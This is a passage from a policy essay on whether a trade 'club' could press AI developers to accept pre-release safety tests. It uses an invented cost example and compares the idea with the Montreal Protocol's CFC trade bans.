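A simple calculation with invented figures shows how far customers could influence a developer to accept a safety duty. In this example, an American developer makes a profit of 25 cents on each dollar of sales. Foreign governments demand that it have each new model tested before releasing it anywhere in the world. This would cost the developer $3 billion a year, mostly from sales lost by releasing each model later.

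- If only the European Union demands the test, the developer risks $8 billion in sales there, or $2 billion in profit. Complying costs more than that, so it leaves Europe.
- If a larger club demands it, including Japan, Britain, India and others, the developer risks $24 billion in sales, or $6 billion in profit. It complies, and is $3 billion better off than if it had left.
- Now suppose it also fears falling behind a rival that does not test. It values its lead at $200 billion and thinks the delay adds 5 percentage points to its chance of losing that lead. This adds an expected cost of $10 billion. Complying now costs $13 billion to protect $6 billion, so it leaves.

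The developer complies as long as

profit at stake > cost of the test + (added chance of losing the lead × value of the lead).

With the larger club, market access is enough only if the added chance of losing is no more than 1.5 percentage points, because the $3 billion profit at stake is 1.5% of $200 billion. If every foreign market joined and the profit at stake rose to $15 billion, the limit would be 7.5 points. A larger club therefore helps, but the developer's fear of losing can grow faster than its foreign sales.

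Binding the rival works better, because if it had to run the same test at the same time, the delay would barely affect who was ahead, and the $6 billion would be enough again. China's participation would therefore matter even to an American developer that sold nothing in China, and American participation would matter to a Chinese developer for the same reason.

The cost also depends on whether a developer can treat each market separately. Suppose the European Union requires tests only before release in Europe. The developer could release its model everywhere else at once and enter Europe a month later. If it earns about $2 billion a year in profit from Europe, the delay costs it about $170 million. Even if the tests cost another $500 million, complying is clearly worthwhile for the European market alone. But the model would already be in use in the rest of the world before it was tested.

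Researchers disagree about which case is more realistic. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument that Europe's AI rules will spread less than its personal data rules did. Companies rebuilt their data systems for Europe and then used them worldwide, but a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the extra documents only to Europeans. The contrary argument is that Europe's code of practice calls for safety measures in the model itself, and making a different model for each market would cost too much. Both arguments may be right about different duties. A developer can easily confine incident reports to one market, while better protection for the model's weights benefits everyone.

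A ban on sales may put less pressure on Chinese developers. Many publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so they may have little foreign revenue to lose, and a ban would not stop people from using the models. A government may also value a lead in AI more than the developer does, because a lead brings the country military and political advantages that earn the developer nothing. The government could therefore forbid a developer to comply with a foreign demand that the developer would have accepted.

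### The Montreal Protocol's growing club

Advocates of a club can point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty with trade bans and almost complete participation. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It could take effect only after at least eleven states, with two-thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals, had ratified it.

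Members stopped importing CFCs from outsiders in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Outsiders that could show they obeyed the limits were exempt. This exemption resembles the fairer treatment the WTO's judges later demanded in the shrimp dispute.

The Montreal Protocol banned members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, so each country that joined left outsiders with fewer trading partners. At first, an outsider lost only a few customers and could still buy the chemicals from other outsiders. From 1990 a fund also paid developing countries' extra costs, and they had ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified. The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade bans much of the credit,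 but the bans, the fund and substitute chemicals all arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

An AI club could copy several of these features, including the exemption for careful non-members and the funding for poorer members. An AI duty would also be lighter in one respect, because developers could sell the same model once it passed the test, whereas CFC makers had to replace their product.

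The comparison with the Montreal Protocol fails mainly because of who started that treaty. The United States was the largest producer of CFCs and pushed for the agreement. Its environmental agency had estimated that, even if the country acted alone, cutting CFCs would cost it about $21 billion and bring over a trillion dollars in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancers. The American government makes no such calculation about binding its AI developers. If an AI club began without the United States and China, its members would also have to give up the best models, whereas the first members of the Montreal Protocol could buy chemicals from one another.

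No country expected to gain a lasting lead over its rivals by making more CFCs while the others cut back. The imaginary developer left the larger club because it feared that a rival would gain such a lead.

CFCs are also easier to detect. An inspector can test the gas in a refrigerator, and in 2018 scientists noticed from air measurements that someone was making a banned CFC again. They later traced much of it to eastern China. The treaty's members also considered banning goods made *with* CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. An AI model is like those circuit boards, because inspecting it does not show whether its developer skipped a test.

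The rule on when the treaty takes effect would be hard to copy as well. Negotiators could require that members together hold two-thirds of the world's AI computing power before any trade ban began, so that no government had to give up the leading models before most of their suppliers had joined. But the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers was in the United States. With a share that large, the United States could keep the ban from starting by staying out.
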